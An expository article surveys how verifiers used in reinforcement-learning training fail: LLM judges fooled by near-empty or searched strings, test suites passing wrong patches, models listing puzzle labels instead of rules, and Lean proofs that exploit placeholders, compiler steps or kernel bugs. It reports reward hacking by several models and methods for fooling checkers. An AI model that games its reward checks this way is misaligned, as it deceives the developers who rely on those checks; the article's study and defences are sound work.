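The obvious remedy for false majorities is evidence from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) has a second model translate each solution into a short program, run it and compare the result with the solution's answer. A solution that passes counts for $\omega$ votes instead of one. Suppose a wrong answer has 12 votes, two of them verified, and the right answer has eight, four of them verified. With $\omega = 5$, the right answer wins with a score of $4 + 4 \times 5 = 24$ against $10 + 2 \times 5 = 20$ for the wrong one.

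This beat plain TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and maths test. The largest gain was on AIME, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 15.8% to 20.8%, an average of one and a half more problems out of 30. Each model gained an average of 1.5 to 2.9 points across the three tests. The effect was much larger on a set of logic puzzles. The untrained model scored 52.1%, plain TTRL lowered its score to 48.6%, and voting with a logic solver's checks raised it to 78.5%.

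The maths check is unreliable. The program runs correctly, but the model that writes it can misread the solution, and the check's verdicts were right only about 73% of the time for the main model. Liao and colleagues therefore keep unverified solutions and give verified ones extra votes. Discarding the unverified solutions worked less well. When a very weak model wrote the programs, the pseudo-labels became less stable than under plain voting.

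Pan and colleagues use no outside tool and train one model both to answer and to verify. After the vote, the model reviews several solutions that reached the winning answer, and the system drops the question if most reviews are negative. To train the model to review, the system treats the winning answer as correct and the rarest answer as incorrect, with equal numbers of each. The balance matters, since a similar method without it, which also used a different training algorithm, ended up rejecting nearly everything.

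Across three models, this improved average accuracy over TTRL by 4.7 to 5.9 points when the models could revise answers they had judged wrong, and by 2.7 to 3.8 points on first answers alone. The accuracy of one model's reviews on MATH-500 rose from 54.0% to 86.5%.

It is a little surprising that this works, since the reviewer learns from the same vote it is supposed to correct. Pan and colleagues argue that the model learns something about the difference between good and bad reasoning even from noisy labels, and that better reviews then lead to cleaner labels. In the one model for which they report it, the reviewer went from catching about 22% of wrong solutions to catching nearly 50%, so it still missed about half.

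Neither Liao and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues tested their method on hostile prompts. Both methods check whether the maths is right, and a response to a combined prompt can get the maths right. With such prompts, better checking might even help the attacker by making the reward for the whole response more dependable.

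## Wrong answers that pass model judges and test suites

A vote among a model's own answers adds no outside evidence. To get some, developers usually ask a second language model whether the answer is right or, if the output is code, run tests on it. If nobody retrains the judge or rewrites the tests, these checks don't drift as the learner changes. But both accept some wrong outputs, and they keep accepting the same ones.

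### What a model judge measures

A simple program that compares answers with a reference answer often rejects correct ones written in an unexpected form. A model judge receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and replies yes or no. On VerifyBench, a collection of answers with human verdicts, one comparison program was right 67% of the time and GPT-4o was right 94%.

That reply depends on two numbers. If $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the scores the model gives to the two words as its next token, the judge accepts when

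$$F = z_{\text{no}} - z_{\text{yes}} < 0.$$

A model judge is instructed to compare a response with a reference answer, but its verdict depends on which word is the more likely continuation of the whole prompt, including the response. A response can therefore change the verdict without containing an answer.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the problem by accident, as reported in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as judge, when the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 further questions, 94% of the trained model's responses were the same stock phrase introducing a line of reasoning, with no reasoning after it. The judge accepted about 90% of all the responses. Nobody had attacked the system; the model had occasionally produced such openers, and training reinforced them because they earned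 the reward.

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten near-empty responses on a range of judges, using three maths benchmarks and two in general reasoning. Some responses were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and the others were generic openers in four languages. None of the responses contains an answer, so every acceptance is an error. The table shows these errors beside each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench.

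| Judge | Near-empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one benchmark | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.50% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.30% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.05% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.00% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.70% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are equally good at judging ordinary answers, but one accepts more than four times as many near-empty answers as the other. A developer choosing between them by their VerifyBench scores would not see this difference. Acceptance rates also depend heavily on the questions. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of near-empty answers on one general benchmark and 28.2% on problems from the AIME maths competition, while o1 accepted 17.6% on school arithmetic and 0.4% on AIME. These models date from 2024 and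 2025, and current judges may behave differently.

Surprisingly, the larger Qwen judge does much worse than the smaller one. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models tend to solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the response. When they removed the question from the judge's input, Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on the MATH benchmark. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it. Removing the question is of limited use outside maths, where a judge often needs it to tell whether two answers mean the same thing. On one general benchmark, the change only cut the rate from 62.3% to 50.1%.

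Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Different judges make overlapping errors, which limits the benefit of using a panel. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, nine frontier judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

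### Automatic search

Zhao and colleagues chose their ten responses by hand, but Li, Wu and Liu (2025) automated the choice in *AdvJudge-Zero*. For each of 50 sampled questions, their program gives the judge model the question and a cue that a solution follows, then collects the most likely continuations of one to seven tokens. It submits each continuation as the response and keeps those that change the judge's verdict from "no" to "yes". The search doesn't start from known attack strings. Because the strings it finds are likely continuations, a model in training could plausibly write them too, which is rarely true of the gibberish that other attack methods produce.

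Li and colleagues tested six general-purpose judges on four benchmarks. In 22 of the 24 judge-benchmark pairs, the strings fooled the judge on more than 90% of the questions. The exceptions were a small Llama model on school arithmetic (69%) and Qwen2.5-7B on a general benchmark (79%). Scored the same way, the ten hand-picked responses averaged 54–72% on three of the benchmarks and 97% on school arithmetic.

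The scoring favors the attacker because it counts an attack on a question as successful if any string in the pool works, and one pool held 936 strings. The median string worked on about 30% of questions. If strings succeeded independently at that rate, seven would be enough to succeed on more than 90% of questions, since $1 - 0.7^7 \approx 0.92$. Only an attacker who can resubmit benefits from the whole pool.

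In these tests the string was also the entire response. A poisoner usually wants the judge to accept particular wrong content, so a fairer test adds the string to the end of a wrong solution. In that test, the average false-accept rate was 58.1% for Omni-Judge, a specialised maths judge built on Llama, 27.5% for the small Llama model, and at most 23% for the general-purpose Qwen and Gemma judges.

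Filtering the input protects only some judges. Many of the strings that fooled Omni-Judge imitated the markers that separate turns in a chat, and removing all strings with these features cut its false-accept rate from 30.4% to 1.4%. The same filter barely helped Qwen3-30B, whose rate fell from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary text also fooled it. A single everyday word followed by a comma passed as correct on 50–87% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

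A string that fools the judge affects training only if the learner writes it. The expected number of rewards for a string at each step is the number of responses, times the share that contain the string, times the share of those that the judge accepts. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) uses this calculation to decide which flaws are worth studying. In one case, a family of strings appeared in 4% of responses and passed 10% of the time, which produced about one reward per step, or 300 over the whole run. A model had exploited a deliberately flawed judge at about that scale. Another judge would have given fewer than 0.17 rewards per step. An outside attacker can submit the string directly, without waiting for the learner to write it.

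Learners can also fool judges with complex output instead of empty answers. *Gaia2* (2026) describes experiments in which an agent learned during training to put increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the judge and led to false acceptances. Adding a general style check stopped the exploit.

### Retraining the judge

Zhao and colleagues' repair was to train a judge to reject opening lines that don't answer the question. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers and had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually just restates the task, and labelled it wrong. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the original and added examples, 180,000 in total, to produce a judge called Master-RM. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data.

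An earlier judge, Multi-sub RM, was trained from the same base model on the same 160,000 answers, so comparing the two judges shows the effect of adding the truncated answers. The middle columns show results from Li and colleagues' later test, which used strings found by search.

| Judge | Ten near-empty responses, average | Searched strings, MATH | Searched strings, AIME | Accuracy, VerifyBench | Accuracy, harder version |
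|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained as a judge | 12.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 89.05% | 80.20% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 10.8% | 2.3% | 95.00% | 82.50% |
| Master-RM | 0.1% | 9.6% | 2.3% | 94.45% | 84.40% |

Master-RM's worst result for a single near-empty response was 2.9%, compared with 11.5% for Multi-sub RM. Master-RM lost only about half a point of accuracy on VerifyBench and gained nearly two points on the harder version. Its agreement with human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa to account for chance, was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM.

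However, the truncated answers made almost no difference against searched strings. Most of the protection came from the ordinary graded answers, which Multi-sub RM already had. Both specialised judges also accepted none of the wrong solutions with a string added at the end, at least in Li and colleagues' tests.

Those tests may overstate Master-RM's robustness, because Li and colleagues reused strings they had found on general-purpose models. A search aimed at Master-RM itself might find strings that fool it more often. Another specialised judge, General-Verifier, accepted the reused strings on at most 4% of questions in any benchmark, but an attack that imitated its chat format succeeded 32% of the time on MATH.

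Li and colleagues also used their strings to retrain judges. This cut Qwen3-30B's false-accept rate on strings from other model families from 98.3% to 0.4%, and the judge still accepted 99.9% of correct answers. The same method failed for Omni-Judge, whose rate went from 30.4% to 32.3%, because a few types of string dominated the training pool. Giving nine types equal weight lowered the rate to 10.0%, and the rate was 12.3% on almost 4,000 strings from a new search on other models. A search on the retrained judges themselves found no strings that worked. Training on only five strings lowered Omni-Judge's false-accept rate to 1.25%, but it then accepted only 83.5% of correct answers.

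### What a test suite measures

A test suite checks a program's results only on the inputs its author thought to include. Suppose the task is to decide whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years that aren't divisible by 400. The suite tests that 2023 is not a leap year and that 2000 and 2024 are. A program that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all three tests but wrongly classifies 1900 and 2100 as leap years.

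Adding random tests is a slow way to find the error. The program is wrong in three years out of every 400, so a hundred randomly chosen years would miss the error with probability

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{400}\right)^{100} \approx 0.47.$$

One test for 1900, written by someone with the century rule in mind, catches it every time.

A program can also pass by storing the three listed answers without calculating anything. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found language models doing much the same on logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and labels every train as eastbound or westbound. The model must write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The verifier runs the rule on the listed trains and checks the labels. Some models skipped the rule and wrote that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is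 eastbound, and so on. GPT-5 once disguised such a list as a rule by referring to particular cars by name.

Helff and colleagues detect this trick by renaming the trains and cars and running the same output again. A list of the original names then gives no correct labels, while a rule about red cars still works. They count an output as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle but fails after the renaming.

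On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 Nano took the shortcut 368 times, GPT-5 Mini at high reasoning effort 83 times and GPT-5 four times. Nearly all the shortcuts came on the harder half of the puzzles. GPT-5 Mini took none at low effort, so it seems to have used some of the extra computation at high effort to find ways around the task. Helff and colleagues describe the behaviour as specific to models trained with RLVR, since GPT-4o and other models without that training never did it. But OLMo-3 32B, also trained with RLVR, took no shortcuts, and a successor with longer training took 13. On the group's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, OpenAI models have the seven highest counts, while about half of the listed configurations, including the newer GPT-5.4 Mini, took no shortcuts.

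To test the cause directly, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the verifier. With the original verifier, the reward began to diverge from the reward under renaming after about 250 steps, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming check as the verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

Renaming catches only shortcuts that depend on names. A model could describe each eastbound train by its colours and shapes and join the descriptions with "or". That list would still pass after renaming, even though it doesn't explain why the trains are eastbound. Testing it on new trains that follow the same rule would reveal the problem.

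### How often passing code is wrong

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from Python projects. The projects' developers wrote the tests for each issue to check one particular fix. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthens these tests in two steps. It first adds tests for relevant lines of code that the old tests never run. It then has a language model write patches that are subtly wrong but pass, and adds tests that catch them.

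The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the 30 best agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the code had to give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original tests used only text passwords, so 25 patches passed even though they never converted other values to text.

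New tests can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues checked theirs by hand and found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the reference fix. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8%. Excluding the 53 tasks instead gives 15.2%.

The number of errors found also depends on how thoroughly the patches are tested. An earlier project, *UTBoost* (2025), found that 15.7% of passing patches were wrong on the 26 Verified tasks where it had detected weak tests. UTBoost's tests rejected only about 1% of Yu and colleagues' 11,041 patches.

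Test suites for small exercises also accept wrong programs. MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extended version adds about 105 per task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small model using the original tests as the reward, then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests. Zhang confirmed that 47.6% of them were wrong, so failing an extra test is only moderate evidence of a bug.

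Passing solutions are wrong much less often when the tests were designed to catch wrong solutions, as in programming contests. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found that four of 216 passing patches (1.85%) were wrong on a debugging benchmark built from contest problems. It also cites a rate of 6.5% for writing code on similar problems, from a sample of 101.

Language models can write tests too, but their tests often reject correct code. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 software issues and ran the tests on 82,579 patches. They had used the official tests to label each patch correct or incorrect. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected 74.1% of the incorrect patches and accepted 76.5% of the correct ones. The best agent's tests reproduced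 the issue and sorted every patch correctly on only 9.2% of tasks. Some of the disagreement may be due to errors in the official tests. In one case Lu and colleagues examined, the official tests checked the order of a list of addresses, although the issue didn't mention order.

### Finding the gaps and closing them

Gaps in a judge are easier to reuse than gaps in a test suite. The same string can pass as a correct answer to thousands of unrelated questions, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the subject. Access to the judge's internal scores helps but isn't essential. Zhao and colleagues searched for sentences similar to the phrases they already had and found new ones that fooled GPT-4o. On school arithmetic, these new phrases passed 26% of the time on average.

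A gap in a test suite is usually specific to one task, and exploiting it takes a program that mostly works. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a practical way to produce such a program, by slightly changing the behaviour of a correct patch and keeping the change if every test still passes. The method is meant for improving tests, but an attacker who can run the tests could also use it. The resulting program is probably better poison than an empty answer, which a minimum-length check would catch. It looks competent, and the attacker chooses which untested behaviour to break.

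Defenders can look for flaws in a verifier before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes testing the verifier with varied wrong outputs to find code checks that run only the visible tests or rely on whatever the program prints. Zhang's version samples 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counts those that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones. The counts closely tracked where the wrong rewards later appeared (a rank correlation of 0.80).

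At least in principle, it is easier to close the gaps in tests than in model judges without rejecting correct answers. A correct program will pass any test whose expected result follows from the task, so a developer can add as many of these tests as they like. The leap-year test for 1900 is an example. Helff and colleagues' renaming has the same property, because a rule about colours and shapes gives the same labels whatever the trains are called. Lu and colleagues' experiment lost correct answers partly because some tests lacked this property. One test required an error message for an empty setting, although neither the issue nor the official tests did.

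Retraining a judge can change its verdict on any answer, so the developer has to measure the effect on correct answers each time. According to *Checking the Checkers*, judges that output a score resist simple tricks better than judges that write a verdict. But one such scoring model for maths, AceMath-7B-RM, rejected 39.2% of correct responses, while wrongly accepting only 2.0% of incorrect ones.

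In a system that trains on the answers it accepts, rejecting correct answers also raises the attacker's share of the training data, as with any overly strict verifier. Valid tests avoid this problem, but even a large test suite leaves most inputs untested. A formal proof covering every input could close that gap.

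## False or empty proofs that pass a proof checker

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. Slides from Lean (2026) include a theorem that compressing any data up to a size limit with a particular program, then decompressing it, gives back the original. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Many AI provers write their proofs in Lean, and their developers use the result of Lean's check as the reward in training.

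### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof as a piece of data of that type. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "if P and Q, then Q and P" is a function that swaps the pair:

$$(p, q) \mapsto (q, p).$$

To check this proof, Lean only has to confirm that the function takes a pair of the first type and returns a pair of the second type. A small program called the kernel checks every proof this way, however long it is.

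People and language models usually write source text with commands called tactics rather than writing such terms directly. A tactic might simplify an expression or search a library for a useful theorem. The front end, a much larger layer of software than the kernel, runs the tactics and builds the term. A faulty tactic normally does no harm, because the term it builds has the wrong type and the kernel rejects it.

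This design works well against honest mistakes. But Lean lets authors define their own tactics and notation, so compiling a proof can run its author's code. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends stricter checks for proofs that may be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

### Unfinished proofs and extra axioms

An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing the placeholder "sorry". Lean fills the gap with an axiom that proves anything, and normally prints a warning. In versions before 4.20.0, one library-search tactic could report success on an unfinished proof without triggering the warning. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found that this bug was behind at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover trained by reinforcement learning. Lean 4.20.0, which fixed the bug,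 came out on June 2, 2025 (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.20.0*, 2025).

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) later examined the same model's results on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. The system accepted a proof if it compiled and its text did not contain the placeholder. When Vamshi and Yang listed the axioms each accepted proof relied on, they had to remove four proofs found with 32 attempts per problem and eight found with 128. Of the proofs found with a tree search, they removed 11 and 19, but they don't attribute the higher numbers to the search itself.

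Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. The DeepSeek cases fit this view, but they come from tests run after training, so they don't show how the model learned to exploit loopholes.

An author can also openly declare a new axiom. If the axiom is the theorem itself, the proof takes one line. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, and only three are standard. Roughly, they state that propositions that imply each other are equal, that equivalent objects become equal when Lean groups them into classes, and that one can choose an element from anything non-empty.

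### Steps that trust the compiler

Some proofs need long calculations. Lean's kernel can do them by applying logical definitions, or the author can have Lean compile the calculation and run it as an ordinary program. The second method is faster, but the proof then depends on the compiled program agreeing with the logical definitions.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean string function whose logical definition and compiled code disagreed. When asked for a piece of text at an extremely distant position, the function returned nothing by its definition but the whole string when compiled. Lean could therefore prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any theorem follows from a contradiction. Trail of Bits used this to get a few lines of nonsense accepted as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whereas Anthropic's genuine formal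 proof is 13 million lines long. The editor showed its usual check marks, but the list of axioms contained an extra entry for the compiled step.

### Getting around the kernel

Code that runs during compilation can add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel, and a debugging option turns off the kernel's checks. The basic remedy is to run everything the compilation stored through a fresh kernel. The official tool lean4checker does this, as does SafeVerify, an independent checker for untrusted proofs.

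Replaying a proof doesn't help if the stored data is malformed in a way the kernel doesn't handle correctly. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) uses a number that no legitimate Lean code could have produced. The kernel's fast arithmetic gave contradictory results about the number's size, which was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem with nothing suspicious in the list of axioms. The proof passed both lean4checker and SafeVerify.

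The proof failed in Comparator, a checker from Lean's developers, because Comparator writes a proof out as text and reads it back before checking it. This turned the malformed number into an ordinary one. SafeVerify's maintainer published a fix about five and a half hours after Hanson's post.

### Faults in the kernel itself

In the summer of 2026, people using AI found several faults in Lean's kernel. With help from GPT-5.6 Sol, Patrick Hulin found one that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). That release fixed the fault on July 22. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks already worked, so it gave an attacker little new power. The fault did not affect Comparator.

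Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. The proof exploited a missing check in the kernel's handling of certain data types. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the exploit worked even against Comparator. Lean's creator recounts the bug's history in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). His team produced a fix an hour after receiving a reduced version of the proof.

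The same file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel, because of an unrelated bug. The proof contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, in a place the official kernel did not check. An accidental error would be very unlikely to hit two unrelated bugs, but an attacker can look for a bug in each kernel separately and combine them. A second kernel therefore adds work for an attacker, but one can't multiply the two kernels' failure rates to get the chance that an attack passes both.

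OpenAI's Daniel Selsam then reported three more ways to prove a contradiction, all of which he had found with the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) contains the first fixes, dated August 21, and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes all three.

One fault came from how the kernel stored its results. If it had found that A equals B and B equals C, it also treated A and C as equal. That is sound logic, but the kernel's direct test sometimes fails to recognise that two expressions are equal, so its answer about A and C could depend on earlier comparisons. A crafted input used this inconsistency to derive a contradiction. The second fault was a check that returned "no" when it should have rejected the expression, and nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too. The third was a memory error in the software the kernel runs on. All three needed deliberately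 constructed input, so they would not have affected ordinary proofs.

Lean now comes with four additional kernels, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision and proved that whatever it accepts is free of contradictions. The proof assumes that a standard form of set theory is consistent, and the official kernel checked the proof. Compiler faults could still affect con-leche, so Lean also includes a version written in Rust, which is unlikely to be affected by the same faults.

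### What hardened checkers do

With SafeVerify or Comparator, the operator first writes a trusted file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. The checker compares each submission with that file. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used SafeVerify to test language models on 492 open conjectures, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used Comparator on 68 harder ones. Both kept the model's working environment separate from the checker. The table shows which step stops each kind of failure.

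| Failure | What stops it |
|---|---|
| The prover alters its own copy of Lean, the library or the statement | Only the proof's source text leaves the prover's environment |
| Code in the proof tampers with the verdict during compilation | Compilation in isolation, with the verdict computed elsewhere |
| The proof establishes an easier theorem, or changes a definition the theorem uses | Comparison with the trusted statement and its definitions |
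| The proof is unfinished, adds an axiom or trusts the compiler | A rule allowing only the three standard axioms |
| A theorem never went through the kernel | Replay through a fresh kernel |
| One kernel has a fault | Several independently written kernels, an option in Comparator |
| The trusted statement doesn't mean what its author intended | Nothing in either checker |

The operator must still trust Lean's logic, the checker's own code and the isolation around it. The check also depends on at least one kernel rejecting each false proof.

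When Adamczewski rechecked one model's results with Comparator, the model's score fell from 147 solved conjectures to 144. Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had run out of resources while checking.

Strict checking is slow, which matters in training, where a single step can produce thousands of proofs. Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026) compared their light checker, AXLE, with two stricter ones, SafeVerify and Comparator, on 1,000 real requests. The median time was about 1 second for AXLE, 10 seconds for SafeVerify and 96 seconds for Comparator. AXLE checks the statement and the axioms but doesn't replay the proof, so code that bypasses the kernel can fool it. Nobody seems to have tried this in the sample, and AXLE agreed with Comparator on all 938 requests that Comparator finished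 within ten minutes.

SafeVerify rejected seven of the 58 proofs that the other two checkers accepted, because it misread the internal names of some helper theorems. A checker can therefore reject a valid proof, just as a test suite can reject a correct program.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it has no access to what the author of the statement meant. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built a deliberate example from the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. An honest version asks for primes $p$ and $q$ with

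$$p + q = n.$$

Karazoupis replaced the equality with a condition that amounts to

$$(p + q) - n = 0.$$

The two conditions look equivalent but differ in Lean, where natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and $6 - 20$ equals 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the second condition for every even $n$ from 6 upwards. All six kernels in an online version of Comparator correctly accepted the proof, since the formal statement is true. But of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis checked, 3 and 3 add up to $n$ only for $n = 6$.

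Such errors also occur by accident. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 formal statements from 13 versions of five widely used benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 findings, many only warnings about risky arithmetic. In 398 cases the fault was certain, for example because the checks found a counterexample. The versions share many problems, so these numbers don't give an error rate for distinct problems. The checks also can't detect every mismatch in meaning.

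One formal statement kept a problem's inequality but left out the question of when the two sides are equal, so it was easier to prove than the original. An early version of another problem included an assumption that was easy to disprove in Lean. Anything follows from a false assumption, so a prover could solve that problem without doing the intended mathematics. A prover mostly wastes time on a false statement, but it can earn a reward for proving one that is trivial by mistake.

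A Lean proof does not by itself show that a written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating a written argument into Lean can change it until Lean accepts the result. They show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the company's written proof. The Lean proof still establishes its own formal statement, but it doesn't verify the written argument.

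Someone has to check that the statement and its definitions match the intended claim, and this work can easily fall behind. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that nobody has yet systematically run the tests needed to interpret that code. Kang and Kim's *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that OpenAI's catalogue of formal proofs lists its review status as unchecked.

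### Admitting only proved items

A sound proof checker has a great advantage for a learner over a judge or a test suite. If the theorem is stated correctly, an accepted proof shows that it is true, however the prover found the proof. A sound checker rejects every wrong proof, so an attacker can't get a false theorem accepted by submitting many of them. But if the checker has a fault, the attacker may need to find it only once. A proof of a contradiction can be reused to prove any theorem, much as a single string can fool a model judge on thousands of questions.

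*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* argues that if training relies on a weak proof checker to accept or reject proofs, models will learn to defeat it. The unfinished proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 make this plausible for simple loopholes. The evidence is weaker for kernel faults, since OpenAI's three were found through adversarial testing.

Strict checking doesn't have to slow training much, because an operator can run a light checker on every proof and Comparator only on those that pass. In Xin and colleagues' sample, Comparator would have run on about 58 proofs instead of 1,000. A false proof that exploited a loophole in the light checker would waste time, but it would still have to pass Comparator to be accepted.

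The operator should also control the statements. If users supply both the theorem and the proof, a hostile user can submit a misleading theorem with a valid proof. Accidental errors in statements also become more common after filtering, because faulty statements are often easier to prove. If 2% of statements are trivial by mistake, and the prover solves all of these but only a tenth of the rest, the faulty ones make up $0.02/(0.02 + 0.098)$, or about 17%, of what the learner admits.

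Keeping every admitted proof is also worthwhile because, when Lean's developers fix a kernel fault, the operator can recheck the whole collection and find any item that relied on it. A judge's one-word verdict can't be rechecked this way. Removing a false proof, however, doesn't reverse the weight updates it has already caused.

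## What happens when wrongly accepted answers become training data

A wrong program or false proof that passes its check starts to do damage when the model trains on it. RLVR typically gives every accepted answer a reward of 1 and every rejected answer 0, so training reinforces accepted errors along with correct answers. The updated model then generates the next batch of answers.

### How reward can rise while correctness falls

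Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. They write the chance that an answer is accepted as $p = p_G + p_H$, where $p_G$ is the chance that it is correct and $p_H$ is the chance that it is wrong but accepted. The average reward equals $p$. They also track $q = p_H/p$, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The table shows an invented example.

| | Before training | After training |
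|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, $p_G$ | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Accepted errors, $p_H$ | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Average reward, $p$ | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Wrong share of accepted answers, $q$ | 0.25 | 0.64 |

The reward has risen by three quarters, although the model now gets fewer questions right. A developer who sees only the verifier's results can't tell this from real progress. Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the training record alone is guaranteed to distinguish the two.

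To see when $q$ grows, divide the possible answers into correct ones ($G$), accepted errors ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$). For each group, let $s$ be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability. This is the direction in which a change of weights raises the group's probability fastest. Training moves the weights along the gradient of the reward,

$$g = p\,[(1-q)\,s_G + q\,s_H].$$

The three probabilities add up to 1, so anything that raises acceptance lowers rejection equally, and $g$ also equals $-(1-p)\,s_N$. Combining the two expressions gives

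$$g = p(1-p)\,[(s_G - s_N) + q\,(s_H - s_G)].$$

The odds that an accepted answer is wrong are $p_H/p_G$, and the logarithm of these odds changes at the rate $(s_H - s_G)\cdot g$. The wrong share therefore grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The term with $q$ is the push towards the error from wrong answers that training already rewards. It is never negative, and a larger wrong share makes it stronger if the gradients stay the same. The other term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, is positive when learning to be right also pushes the model towards the error. For example, learning to match the listed test results favours correct programs over rejected ones, but it may favour a program that merely stores those results even more than the correct ones. Leakage can also be negative, and it then opposes the first term and may outweigh it.

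In the simplest model, each group has its own score and the groups share no weights. Leakage is then $-1$ and the pull is $2q$, so the wrong share grows only if more than half of the accepted answers are already wrong. In the table, $q$ starts at 0.25, so it would fall in this model. In real models it can grow from there only because they use the same weights for all their answers.

A growing wrong share doesn't always reduce correctness, because the model may also be getting more answers accepted. Correct answers change at the rate

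$$\dot p_G = (1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q,$$

where a dot means a rate of change. Correctness falls when the shift towards errors costs more than the rise in acceptance brings in.

### Two tests of the condition

Moya and colleagues first used a small simulated learner that chooses among answers with known labels. It began with two thirds of its choices accepted, leakage of $-1$ and a pull of $4q$. When $q$ started at 0.1, the sum of leakage and pull was negative, and reward and correctness both improved. When $q$ started at 0.3, correctness rose for a while and then fell, and when $q$ started at 0.5, correctness fell throughout.

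They then kept $q$ at 0.3 and changed only the features of the rejected answers. Correctness kept rising with leakage of $-3$ but soon began to fall with leakage of $+1$. So even in this simple simulation, knowing how often a verifier accepts errors is not enough to predict how training will affect correctness.

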